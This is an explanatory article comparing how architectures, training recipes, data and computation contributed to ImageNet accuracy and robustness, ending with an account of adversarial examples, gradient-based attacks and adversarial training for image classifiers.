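New architectures raised top-1 accuracy by two to three percentage points between the ResNets of 2015 and the best convolutional designs of 2022, when comparing networks that need similar computation and train on the same ImageNet photographs. Better training recipes added about three points. Among modern designs, the choice between convolution and attention usually changes accuracy by less than one point. These figures are for networks trained without adversarial examples.

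Leaderboards can't isolate an architecture's contribution, because a new architecture usually comes with more data, more parameters and a newer training recipe. For example, *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a network that combines convolution with attention. Its best version scored 90.88% on ImageNet, 1.7 points more than NFNet-F4+, a purely convolutional network. But that version was pretrained on about three billion photographs from Google's JFT collection, and NFNet-F4+ on 300 million. Among networks pretrained on 300 million photographs with similar training resources, CoAtNet scored 89.77% and NFNet-F4+ 89.2%, a lead of 0.6 points. The other 1.1 points came with ten times as many photographs and a larger network.

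### One architecture, several recipes

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the ResNet-50 architecture and ImageNet's training photographs fixed and changed only the training recipe. Accuracy was 75.3% with the original 2015 recipe, 76.1% with the one in a standard software library, and 80.4% with their best.

Their recipe trains the network on each photograph 600 times instead of 90. It distorts the photographs at random, blends pairs of them or pastes part of one into another, and trains the network to name everything in the mixture. It also uses a newer method of adjusting the parameters. Longer training explains only part of the gain, since a version trained for only 100 passes, on smaller pictures, still reached 78.1% accuracy.

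Some of the accuracy gains from new architectures in the 2010s disappear when the older design is also trained with the new recipe. ResNeXt-50, which splits its filters into groups, was 1.5 points ahead of ResNet-50 with the library's recipes (77.6% against 76.1%), but only 0.1 points ahead with the 600-pass recipe. A ResNet-50 with the reweighting blocks of the 2017 competition winner went from 0.6 points ahead of the plain version to 0.4 behind. But Wightman and colleagues had tuned the recipe for the plain ResNet-50, so these comparisons favour it. ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, scored 80.4% with the same recipe, against 81.8% with its own.

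Training two architectures in the same way doesn't make a comparison fair. Wightman and colleagues showed this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many parameters. They tuned a training recipe for each network, with 300 passes through the data, and then trained each network with each recipe.

| ImageNet accuracy | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
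| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Which network is more accurate depends on the training recipe. When each is trained with its best recipe, the transformer, DeiT-S, leads ResNet-50 by 0.5 points. That gap is probably not due to chance alone, because when Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points. On ImageNetV2, the newer replica of the test, DeiT-S leads by 69.2% to 67.9%.

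The better recipe raised accuracy on both tests. The retrained ResNet-50 scored 80.4% on ImageNet and 68.7% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 69.0% on ImageNetV2 for a network with that ImageNet score, so by that measure the recipe added no effective robustness.

### Rebuilding a ResNet without attention

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, separated the effects of the training recipe from those of the network's design. They changed a ResNet-50 one step at a time until it resembled a Swin transformer in everything except attention. Swin is a vision transformer in which patches exchange information only within small windows. The first step changed the training recipe, and after that the recipe stayed the same and computation stayed roughly constant.

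| Change | Accuracy | Billions of operations per picture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with the older recipe | 76.1% | 4.1 |
| Modern recipe with 300 passes | 78.8% | 4.1 |
| Layers distributed differently along the network | 79.4% | 4.5 |
| Picture cut into small patches at the entrance | 79.5% | 4.4 |
| Filters that each cover a single map, and more maps | 80.5% | 5.3 |
| Blocks that are wide in the middle and narrow at the ends | 80.6% | 4.6 |
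| Filters of 7 by 7 instead of 3 by 3, placed earlier in the block | 80.6% | 4.2 |
| Smoother activation function | 80.6% | 4.2 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% | 4.2 |
| Fewer normalisation steps, of another kind | 81.5% | 4.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the maps | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| *Swin-T, for comparison* | 81.3% | 4.5 |

(An activation function is a simple curve that the network applies to each number between layers. Normalisation rescales the numbers to a standard range.)

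The training recipe and the new design contributed about equally to the gain in accuracy. The recipe added 2.7 percentage points and the design 3.2. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet-200, which needs more than three times as much computation, the recipe added 2.9 points and the design 2.5, for a final accuracy of 83.6%.

The exact split between architecture and training depends on how well the old design is trained. With the 300-pass training recipe of Wightman and colleagues, ResNet-50 averages 79.7% accuracy, only 2.3 points below the finished network, ConvNeXt. A recipe tuned as carefully for ConvNeXt might widen the gap again.

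Several steps contributed to the design gain. The largest contribution, one point, came from the single-map filters and the extra maps, which together increased computation by about 20%. Removing most of the activation functions added 0.7 points without increasing computation. Larger filters are the change most like attention, because they connect positions that are farther apart. Together with the rearrangement they required, they left accuracy unchanged and reduced computation by a tenth. Filters larger than 7 by 7 brought no further benefit. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers had studied each of these changes separately over the previous decade but had not combined them.

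### Convolution against attention, from one million to four billion photographs

The finished ConvNeXt family makes it possible to compare convolution and attention in networks of the same size, trained on the same photographs.

| Training photographs | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | ConvNeXt-T, 82.1% | Swin-T, 81.3% |
| 1.28 million | ConvNeXt-B, 83.8% | Swin-B, 83.5% |
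| 1.28 million | ConvNeXt-L with a uniform grid, 82.6% | ViT-L, 82.6% |
| 14 million, then ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, 85.8% | Swin-B, 85.2% |
| 14 million, then ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L, 86.6% | Swin-L, 86.3% |

The uniform version of ConvNeXt keeps the same grid of positions throughout, as the original vision transformer does. The convolutional networks in the table match the transformers or score slightly higher. Data and size matter more here than the choice between the two architectures. Pretraining on 14 million photographs added 2.0 points to ConvNeXt-B's score. ConvNeXt-L has almost seven times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-T and scored 2.2 points higher when both were trained on ImageNet alone (84.3% against 82.1%).

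The results at 14 million photographs show no sign that convolution is handicapped by its built-in assumption that a pattern means the same wherever it occurs. Many researchers expected transformers to outperform convolutional networks once there was enough data. The assumption helps when there are few photographs, but with billions, a transformer can learn the same thing if it is useful and something better if it isn't, so building it in might become a handicap. The results at 14 million are a weak test of this, because Swin's windows bring back part of the assumption.

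Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested the idea with far more data. They pretrained NFNets, a convolutional family from 2021, on about four billion labelled photographs from JFT, after removing near-copies of ImageNet pictures. As they increased the computation from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) on held-out JFT photographs fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, the same kind of scaling law that language models follow.

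After further training on ImageNet, the largest NFNet scored 90.4%. The transformer ViT-g/14 had scored 90.2% after pretraining on the three-billion-photograph version of JFT. Smith and colleagues estimate that this pretraining would take 120,000 core-hours on the same chips. A larger transformer, ViT-G/14, had scored 90.45% with an estimated 280,000 core-hours. The best NFNet without extra data had scored 86.8%, so pretraining added 3.6 points, many times the difference between the NFNet and the transformers.

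Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is flexible enough and trains stably. They see no strong evidence that pretrained transformers beat pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison. NFNet runs especially well on the chips they used, so its apparent efficiency may not carry over to other hardware. Three of the four researchers had also designed NFNet, but the transformer scores came from other groups, who had a strong incentive to make them as high as possible.

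A more serious limitation is that, at around 90% accuracy, faulty and ambiguous labels may keep ImageNet from separating a better network from a worse one. The near-tie therefore shows that convolutional networks can reach about the same accuracy with similar computation, but a cleaner test might still reveal a difference.

Both Smith and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mention that transformers are also convenient for systems that combine pictures with other inputs, such as text. ImageNet doesn't measure this practical advantage.

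### Small alterations and unfamiliar pictures

Two networks with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs may still differ on altered or unfamiliar ones. Around 2021, several papers claimed that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks (CNNs). In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues objected that these papers had compared networks of different sizes, such as a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and a transformer with 86 million, and had often trained them differently. Bai's team trained a ResNet-50 and a transformer, DeiT-S, for 100 passes each through ImageNet, and they reached 76.9% and 76.8% accuracy.

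They then ran AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, on ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. When the attacks could change each colour value by only a quarter of a brightness step, ResNet-50 kept 17.8% accuracy and DeiT-S 22.1%. At the usual ImageNet limit of four steps (4/255), both fell to 0%. Adversarial training made both models more robust, and they were equally robust when they used the same activation function.

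The transformer DeiT-S withstood an attack with textured patches better than ResNet-50 did, but the whole difference came from how the two were trained. With patches covering up to a tenth of the picture, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Only DeiT-S had been trained on photographs with parts of other photographs pasted into them. When Bai and colleagues added this to ResNet-50's training, its accuracy under the attack rose to 49.1%, and with random distortions as well it reached 52.4%.

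On unfamiliar pictures, however, DeiT-S trained with its default recipe beat ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, 9.9 on ImageNet-C (which adds noise, blur and weather effects to photographs) and 4.7 on a version of ImageNet with scrambled textures. Bai and colleagues attributed the lead mainly to attention, because changing the rest of the training had little effect. The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair to ResNet-50 because the test is made up of images that ResNet-50 got wrong, but the other two tests don't have this flaw.

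Two of the same researchers helped to overturn the explanation a year later. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) modified convolutional networks by splitting the input picture into patches, enlarging the filters, and removing some activation and normalisation layers. The resulting networks were at least as robust as transformers on unfamiliar pictures, without using attention. All three changes are also among the steps that turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt.

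The paper that introduced ConvNeXt reports similar results for networks trained on ImageNet alone. ConvNeXt-T correctly classified 47.2% of the artworks in ImageNet-R and 33.8% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 41.3% and 29.1% for Swin-T, and 36.1% and 24.1% for ResNet-50 with the older training recipe. So design affects how accurately a network classifies unfamiliar pictures, but ConvNeXt's gain doesn't come from attention, which it doesn't use. Pretraining on 14 million photographs, together with larger input pictures, had a larger effect on artworks, raising ConvNeXt-B's accuracy from 51.3% to 64.9%.

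Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, also found no clear winner between ConvNeXt and the best transformers of the time. Both relied too much on texture, backgrounds and the simplest available cue. This fits the ImageNet-9 results, in which better designs made fewer errors but relied on backgrounds about as much as earlier ones.

### Dividing the credit since AlexNet

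Controlled experiments show what one change does to one network. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to divide up the whole improvement since AlexNet. Working at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, they collected the accuracy, training computation, number of training images and publication year of many ImageNet models, and fitted the formula

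$$\text{accuracy}=\sigma(C)\cdot\sigma(D),$$

$$C=\alpha_1+\alpha_2(\text{year}-2012)+\alpha_3\log(\text{computation}),$$

$$D=\beta_1+\beta_2(\text{year}-2012)+\beta_3\log(\text{images}).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either computation or data limits accuracy. The terms containing the year represent algorithmic progress, meaning everything that made later models more accurate with the same computation and number of images.

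Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. In the invented example from earlier, more data alone removes 3 points of error, a larger model alone removes 2, and both together remove 10. More data therefore contributes 3 points if it comes before the larger model and 8 if it comes after, so its share is 5.5 points and the larger model's is 4.5. This is a reasonable convention for splitting a joint effect, but other splits would be consistent with the same results.

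| From | To | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed most in the early years, when everyone trained on the same photographs. Between ResNet-50 and the large vision transformers, they account for about a third of the improvement. That third covers new architectures, new training recipes and better software together, because the formula represents algorithms only by year and can't separate them. The computation column likewise combines larger models with longer training, which the ResNet-50 experiments counted as part of the recipe.

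The fitted formula also implies that algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of four to 25 months. An earlier study found a halving time of 16 months for matching AlexNet's accuracy. The halving time depends heavily on the target accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, it is about eight months for 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%, because older designs would need enormous amounts of computation to reach 88%, if they could reach it at all.

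The shares are about as uncertain as the halving time. Computation and data both grew over the years, so the formula can't easily separate their effects from each other or from the effect of the date. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress, and report that quite different parameter values sometimes fit their small data set almost equally well. Some designs also help only at a certain scale. They cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who updated a 1989 digit-recognition network with modern techniques. He more than halved its error rate without extra data or computation, but a tiny vision transformer using the same amount of computation did badly. The value of a new architecture therefore depends on how much computation is available, which a fixed share can't show.

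### 36 models and six kinds of alteration

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fitted simpler formulas to errors on altered pictures. They took 36 published models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and tested them on six kinds of alteration:

- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
- a pattern of circles laid over the picture, at four strengths
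- grids of coloured polygons laid over the picture
- objects cut out and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- the noise, blur and weather effects of ImageNet-C
- the artworks of ImageNet-R

For each kind they calculated the average attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that the alteration turned wrong, and then averaged the six results. Taken alone, ten times more training images goes with a rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times more parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. With both in one formula, where $n$ is the number of training images and $p$ the number of parameters, the attack success rate in per cent is

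$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10} n-12.53\log_{10} p.$$

Ten times more data now goes with a drop of only 0.46 points, against 12.5 for ten times more parameters.

The effect of data shrinks this much because larger models usually train on more images (the correlation, on logarithmic scales, is 0.59). The coefficients imply that, among these 36 models, those trained on ten times as many images tended to have about 1.6 times as many parameters. In the two-variable formula, those extra parameters account for 2.7 of the 3.2 points, which leaves about 0.5 for the images.

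### Where the formula misses

ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters and trained on 1.2 million images. The formula gives

$$137.67-0.46\times 6.08-12.53\times 7.41\approx 42\%.$$

DINOv2-G, the largest model in a family trained without labels or captions, has 1.14 billion parameters and trained on 142 million images:

$$137.67-0.46\times 8.15-12.53\times 9.06\approx 20\%.$$

DINOv2-G's actual error rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all 36 models, while ResNet-50's was close to 50%. The formula predicts a difference of about 22 points between them, but the real difference is nearly 40. It would predict 10.3% only for a model more than six times as large as DINOv2-G. The prediction is even further off for SwinV2-L, a transformer trained on 14 million labelled images. The formula predicts 30%, but the actual rate was 16.8%.

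Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to the careful selection of its training images. They note that the best SigLIP models only came close to it, despite training on about 155 times as many images from the web. Selection may well be part of the explanation, but the training recipe may be too, because it included colour changes and blur, which are also in the test. Only the DINOv2 models in the sample used this collection of images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from that of the recipe.

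The training recipe can have a large effect. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for three more passes over ImageNet, with polygon masks on half of the photographs. Before this extra training, one mask of five-sided shapes, which the network never trained on, made 38.7% of its correct answers wrong. Afterwards, the mask made less than 16% wrong. The number of parameters did not change. The network also improved on masks with other shapes and strengths, but not on masks in new colours.

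### Is the effect of data really so small?

The figure of 0.46 points probably understates how much a given model gains from more data. The effect appears larger in the few pairs of models in the sample that differ mainly in their training images.

| Model | Training images | Attack success rate | Actual drop | Drop predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 on MetaCLIP data | 400 million, then 2.5 billion | 27.1%, then 24.3% | 2.8 points | 0.4 points |
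| BEiTv2-B | 1.2 million, then 14 million | 25.4%, then 20.1% | 5.3 points | 0.5 points |

Two pairs are weak evidence, and the second BEiTv2 model also had an extra stage of training. But in both pairs, the actual drop is at least seven times the predicted drop.

One reason is that the number of images is correlated with their source. Most of the models with the largest training sets are image-text models trained on web pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted these web-trained models separately from the others and found that their error rates were six to seven points higher at the same data size. Within each group, ten times more data went with a drop of 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 when all models were fitted together. A single fit therefore makes more data look less useful than it is within either group. However, the separate fits don't account for model size, so they can't replace the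 two-variable formula.

The source of the training images affects the error rate even when the number of images and the size of the model are the same. Two CLIP models of the same size, each trained on two billion images from different sources, had error rates of 24.0% and 18.5%.

Differences in evaluation add to the problem. The CLIP models classified pictures from written class names and had no training on ImageNet. A few others kept their features frozen and had only a new last layer fitted to ImageNet, while the supervised networks had trained on ImageNet throughout. As the CLIP results on ImageNetV2 showed, adapting a model to ImageNet can change its accuracy on ordinary and unfamiliar pictures by different amounts. The evaluation method varies with the kind of model, which in turn varies with the amount of data, so the coefficients include some of the method's effect. The attack success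 rate also leaves out pictures that a model misclassified before the attack, so weaker models are tested on an easier selection.

### Model size is not architecture

The 12.5 points for ten times more parameters don't directly measure the effect of architecture. A ResNet and a vision transformer compute quite different things, but the formula would make the same prediction for both if they had equally many parameters and training images. Only three of the 36 models are mainly convolutional (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-L and a YOLO classifier), which is too few to estimate the effect of convolution or attention.

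It also makes the estimate for size less reliable. The YOLO classifier and ResNet-50 are two of the three smallest models in the sample, and both were trained only on ImageNet. Some of their weakness may come from their design, training recipe or data, but the formula counts it as an effect of size. The controlled comparisons of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and Swin are much better evidence on architecture, although they cover far fewer kinds of alteration.

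Zimmerli and colleagues chose most of their patterns and strengths in advance and applied the same ones to every model, without searching for the change that would fool a particular model on a particular picture. Their alterations are therefore not worst-case attacks, although the paper calls them adversarial attacks. A model can have a fairly low average rate and still fail badly under one alteration. The CLIP model with an average rate of 24.0% lost 87.7% of its correct answers under the strongest circle pattern. A low rate also doesn't imply that a model would resist an attacker who can search with full knowledge of the network. DINOv2-G's 10.3% is therefore not comparable with the results of AutoAttack, which reduced the accuracy of both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S to zero with changes far smaller than these masks.

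## Why did ordinary progress leave adversarial errors in place?

Ordinary training lowers the average penalty on unaltered pictures. A network can do very well by that measure even if a tiny change to almost any picture would fool it. Larger data sets, larger networks and better designs therefore reduced ordinary errors but gave little protection against an attacker who knows the network's parameters. Making a network robust takes a different kind of training, which uses several times as much computation and seems to need more data.

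### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest alteration $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong answer $l$ for a picture $x$:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,$$

where $x+r$ must still be a valid picture. They could only solve this approximately, but they found an alteration that people could hardly see for every picture they tried, on every network they tried. One of the networks was AlexNet. They made it answer "ostrich" for photographs of other things, with a typical change of less than two brightness steps out of 255.

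Random noise does far less damage than adversarial alterations. One small network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.6%. Adversarial alterations with a typical size of 0.058, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training picture. Random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5%.

The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, including networks with a different number of layers or trained on a separate half of the data. If the networks made these errors only because each had overfitted its own training set, pictures altered to fool one would probably not fool the others.

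### Many small changes add up

Two of the same researchers soon proposed a simple explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a linear classifier, which multiplies each colour value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. If an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the score changes by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\delta_i\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

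where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ the average absolute weight. The attacker reaches this maximum by raising every value with a positive weight and lowering every value with a negative one. Each change is tiny, but they all push the score the same way, so the total grows with the number of inputs.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by the limit of 4/255 in the most harmful direction can shift the score by $150{,}528\times 4/255\approx 2{,}361$ times the average weight size. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of them cancel. For $n$ weights of equal size $m$ and changes of size $\varepsilon$, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt n$, or about 6 times the weight size. The worst change shifts the score 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. If the correct class leads by 100 times the average weight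 size, the worst change is more than 20 times what is needed to overturn that lead, while random noise would practically never overturn it.

The worst-case shift grows with $n$ if the average weight stays the same. Weights usually shrink as inputs are added. If they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the effect of random noise stays constant, but the worst-case shift still grows with $\sqrt n$.

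Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed that linear classifiers have this weakness. When an attack changed pixel brightness by up to a quarter of the full range, the error rate of a classifier that told threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read such digits easily because the originals are almost purely black and white. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train.

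### One-step and repeated attacks

If a network is nearly linear around a picture, its gradient can stand in for the weights. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each colour value, that gives how fast the training penalty $L$ rises as that value rises. An attacker with full knowledge of the network can compute it in one backward pass and move every value by the full limit in the harmful direction:

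$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, the standard one-step attack. It made a digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4% of its test images, and it made a network for CIFAR-10's tiny photographs misclassify 87.2%.

The gradient changes along the way, so an attacker does better to take short steps and compute it afresh each time:

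$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value beyond the limit back to it. This attack, called projected gradient descent, usually starts from a random point within the limit.

A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different alterations, but with nearly the same penalty. The researchers concluded that other attacks that use only gradients would probably not find alterations with a much higher penalty, although every run could have missed a rare one.

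Many image-recognition networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible pictures. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its one-step adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of the view that adversarial errors arise because networks behave too linearly.

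Newer measurements suggest that the gradient gives a harmful direction but tends to overstate the harm that a single step does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained networks and compared the linear prediction with how far one step actually reduced the correct class's lead over its closest rival. In 39,172 cases, the step never increased the lead, and in 93% of them it reduced the lead by no more than predicted. However, they allowed only very small changes, for which a linear prediction should work best.

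### Predictive patterns that people do not see

The linear explanation shows how small changes add up, but not why training would give a network weights that respond to faint patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these patterns do predict the label. Training therefore rewards a network for using them, as it does for using backgrounds.

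They call any number $f(x)$ computed from a picture a feature. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted alteration:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

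Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn such features by building a training set with labels that look wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", even though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

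| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class, with that class as the label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class, with that class as the label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give only 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs. The last row is more convincing because all dogs there might carry the label "cat", so a network that relied on the visible animal would get real dogs wrong. In the version with random classes, a little information about visible features can leak into the labels, which may explain a small part of the accuracy.

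Researchers built pictures that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was considerably more robust than an ordinary one, so vulnerability depends partly on what the training pictures contain.

Shared features would also explain why the same altered picture fools several networks. Among five architectures, those that learned most from the oddly labelled pictures were also fooled most often by alterations made for the original network.

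Not every adversarial example fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite alterations, made by another researcher, that do not fool other networks and teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes a broader objection. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and the paper disputes that it can.

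### What the explanations imply about scale

The linear and feature explanations are compatible, since the first covers how a small change to an image has its effect and the second covers why the network is sensitive to that change. Neither gives much reason to expect ordinary scaling to reduce adversarial errors.

On the linear account, training on more photographs would change the weights, but nothing in ordinary training reduces the sum of their absolute values enough to stop an attacker. A larger network built from the same nearly linear parts would have the same problem. Larger input pictures could make it worse by giving the attacker more pixel values to change.

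If the feature account is right, more photographs from the same sources would help a network find faint predictive patterns and use them more accurately. Ilyas and colleagues say the vulnerability will remain unless training discourages networks from using these features. This is harder to fix with new photographs than a reliance on backgrounds. Pictures of cows on beaches break the link between class and scenery, but it is hard to collect pictures that break a link people cannot see.

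Scale should help more if adversarial examples are mostly blind spots of individual networks, and there is some evidence that it helps. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks were somewhat more robust to one-step attacks even without adversarial training, especially when the attacks could make only small changes to the image.

### Large models under full-knowledge attacks

At the limits that researchers normally use, scale has not protected models trained without attacks. In tests by Bai and colleagues, two ImageNet-trained networks fell to 0% accuracy at a limit of 4/255. CLIP learned from hundreds of times as many pictures, but *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that unmodified CLIP also fell to 0.0%, on all of eight data sets, under a 100-step attack with the same limit. Without an attack, its accuracy on those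 data sets ranged from 23.9% to 94.0% and averaged 61.4%.

A score of zero for every model can't show whether some are less fragile than others, so Huang and colleagues used much smaller changes. Their 42 networks included three sizes of DINOv2, four CLIP models, and ConvNeXt and Swin networks. They fitted a new last layer to each for 100 ImageNet classes, and ordinary accuracy ranged from about 86% to 98%. They limited the combined size of all changes to a picture to 0.25. If an attacker spreads that evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each color value changes by about a sixth of a brightness step.

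Even then, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 kept only 8.4% of its correct answers after a 200-iteration attack, and two CLIP models built on ResNets kept less than 5% after 50 iterations. Some networks did better, but most of them failed at a limit of 0.4, which is still only about a quarter of a step per value. So the choice of architecture and pretraining may matter for extremely small changes, but the advantage disappears well before 4/255.

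Large models can handle many kinds of visible damage to a picture, as DINOv2 did in tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, and still have no defence against changes computed from their own gradients.

### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is to include the attacker in training. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ with a low average penalty. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for parameters with a low average penalty after the worst permitted alteration of each picture:

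$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. Neither has an exact solution for a deep network, so training alternates between them. One training step on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random point within the limit of 8/255.
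2. Take seven attack steps of 2/255 each, computing the gradient with respect to the picture every time. The parameters stay fixed.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the parameters on the altered pictures, with their original labels, and adjust the parameters once.

With seven attack steps, each update takes eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training, so it needs roughly eight times as much computation. Training on handwritten digits used 40 attack steps, or 41 passes per update. The attack has to start again with every batch because the network's parameters have changed and old alterations to the images may no longer work.

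Versions of adversarial training that need less computation are less reliable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary pictures and one-step attacks, which took about twice the usual computation. The network's error under a one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when larger alterations were allowed, networks trained this way learned to resist one-step attacks but had no resistance to multi-step attacks.

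Training a CIFAR-10 network on seven-step attacks raised its error on unaltered test pictures from 4.8% to 12.7%. The network still misclassified 43.9% of test pictures under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 54.2% under a 20-step attack.

According to the feature explanation, adversarial training lowers accuracy because it stops the network from using patterns that are predictive but easy to reverse. Network size also matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A small network that could learn to recognize digits from ordinary pictures gave the same answer for every picture when it was trained against strong attacks.

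### Why robust learning can need more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported that adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 could classify the training pictures correctly even under attack. On test pictures, their accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. The networks had enough capacity to be robust on the pictures they had trained on, but that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

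They studied the cause in a deliberately simple model. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each "picture" is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma z.$$

The list $\theta^*$ is the typical member of class $+1$, and one can think of each of its entries as $1$ or $-1$. Each entry of $z$ is independent noise from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. A natural way to learn is to average the examples, after reversing the sign of those from class $-1$, which gives

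$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i=\theta^*+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g,$$

where $g$ is again random noise. The classifier answers with the sign of $w\cdot x$.

With few training examples, the weights $w$ are mostly noise. The noise does little harm on ordinary inputs, because positive and negative errors largely cancel when the products of weights and inputs are added up. But an attacker can move the score by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$, and errors of either sign tend to increase that sum.

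Suppose $d$ is again 150,528, with $\sigma=12$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. After training on a single example, the classifier has an ordinary error of about 0.4%, but the attacker can move the score by about 2.4 times its usual size and so almost always succeeds. With 12 examples, the attacker can move it by only about 0.7 times its usual size, and the error under attack falls below 1%. In this case robust learning takes 12 times as many examples.

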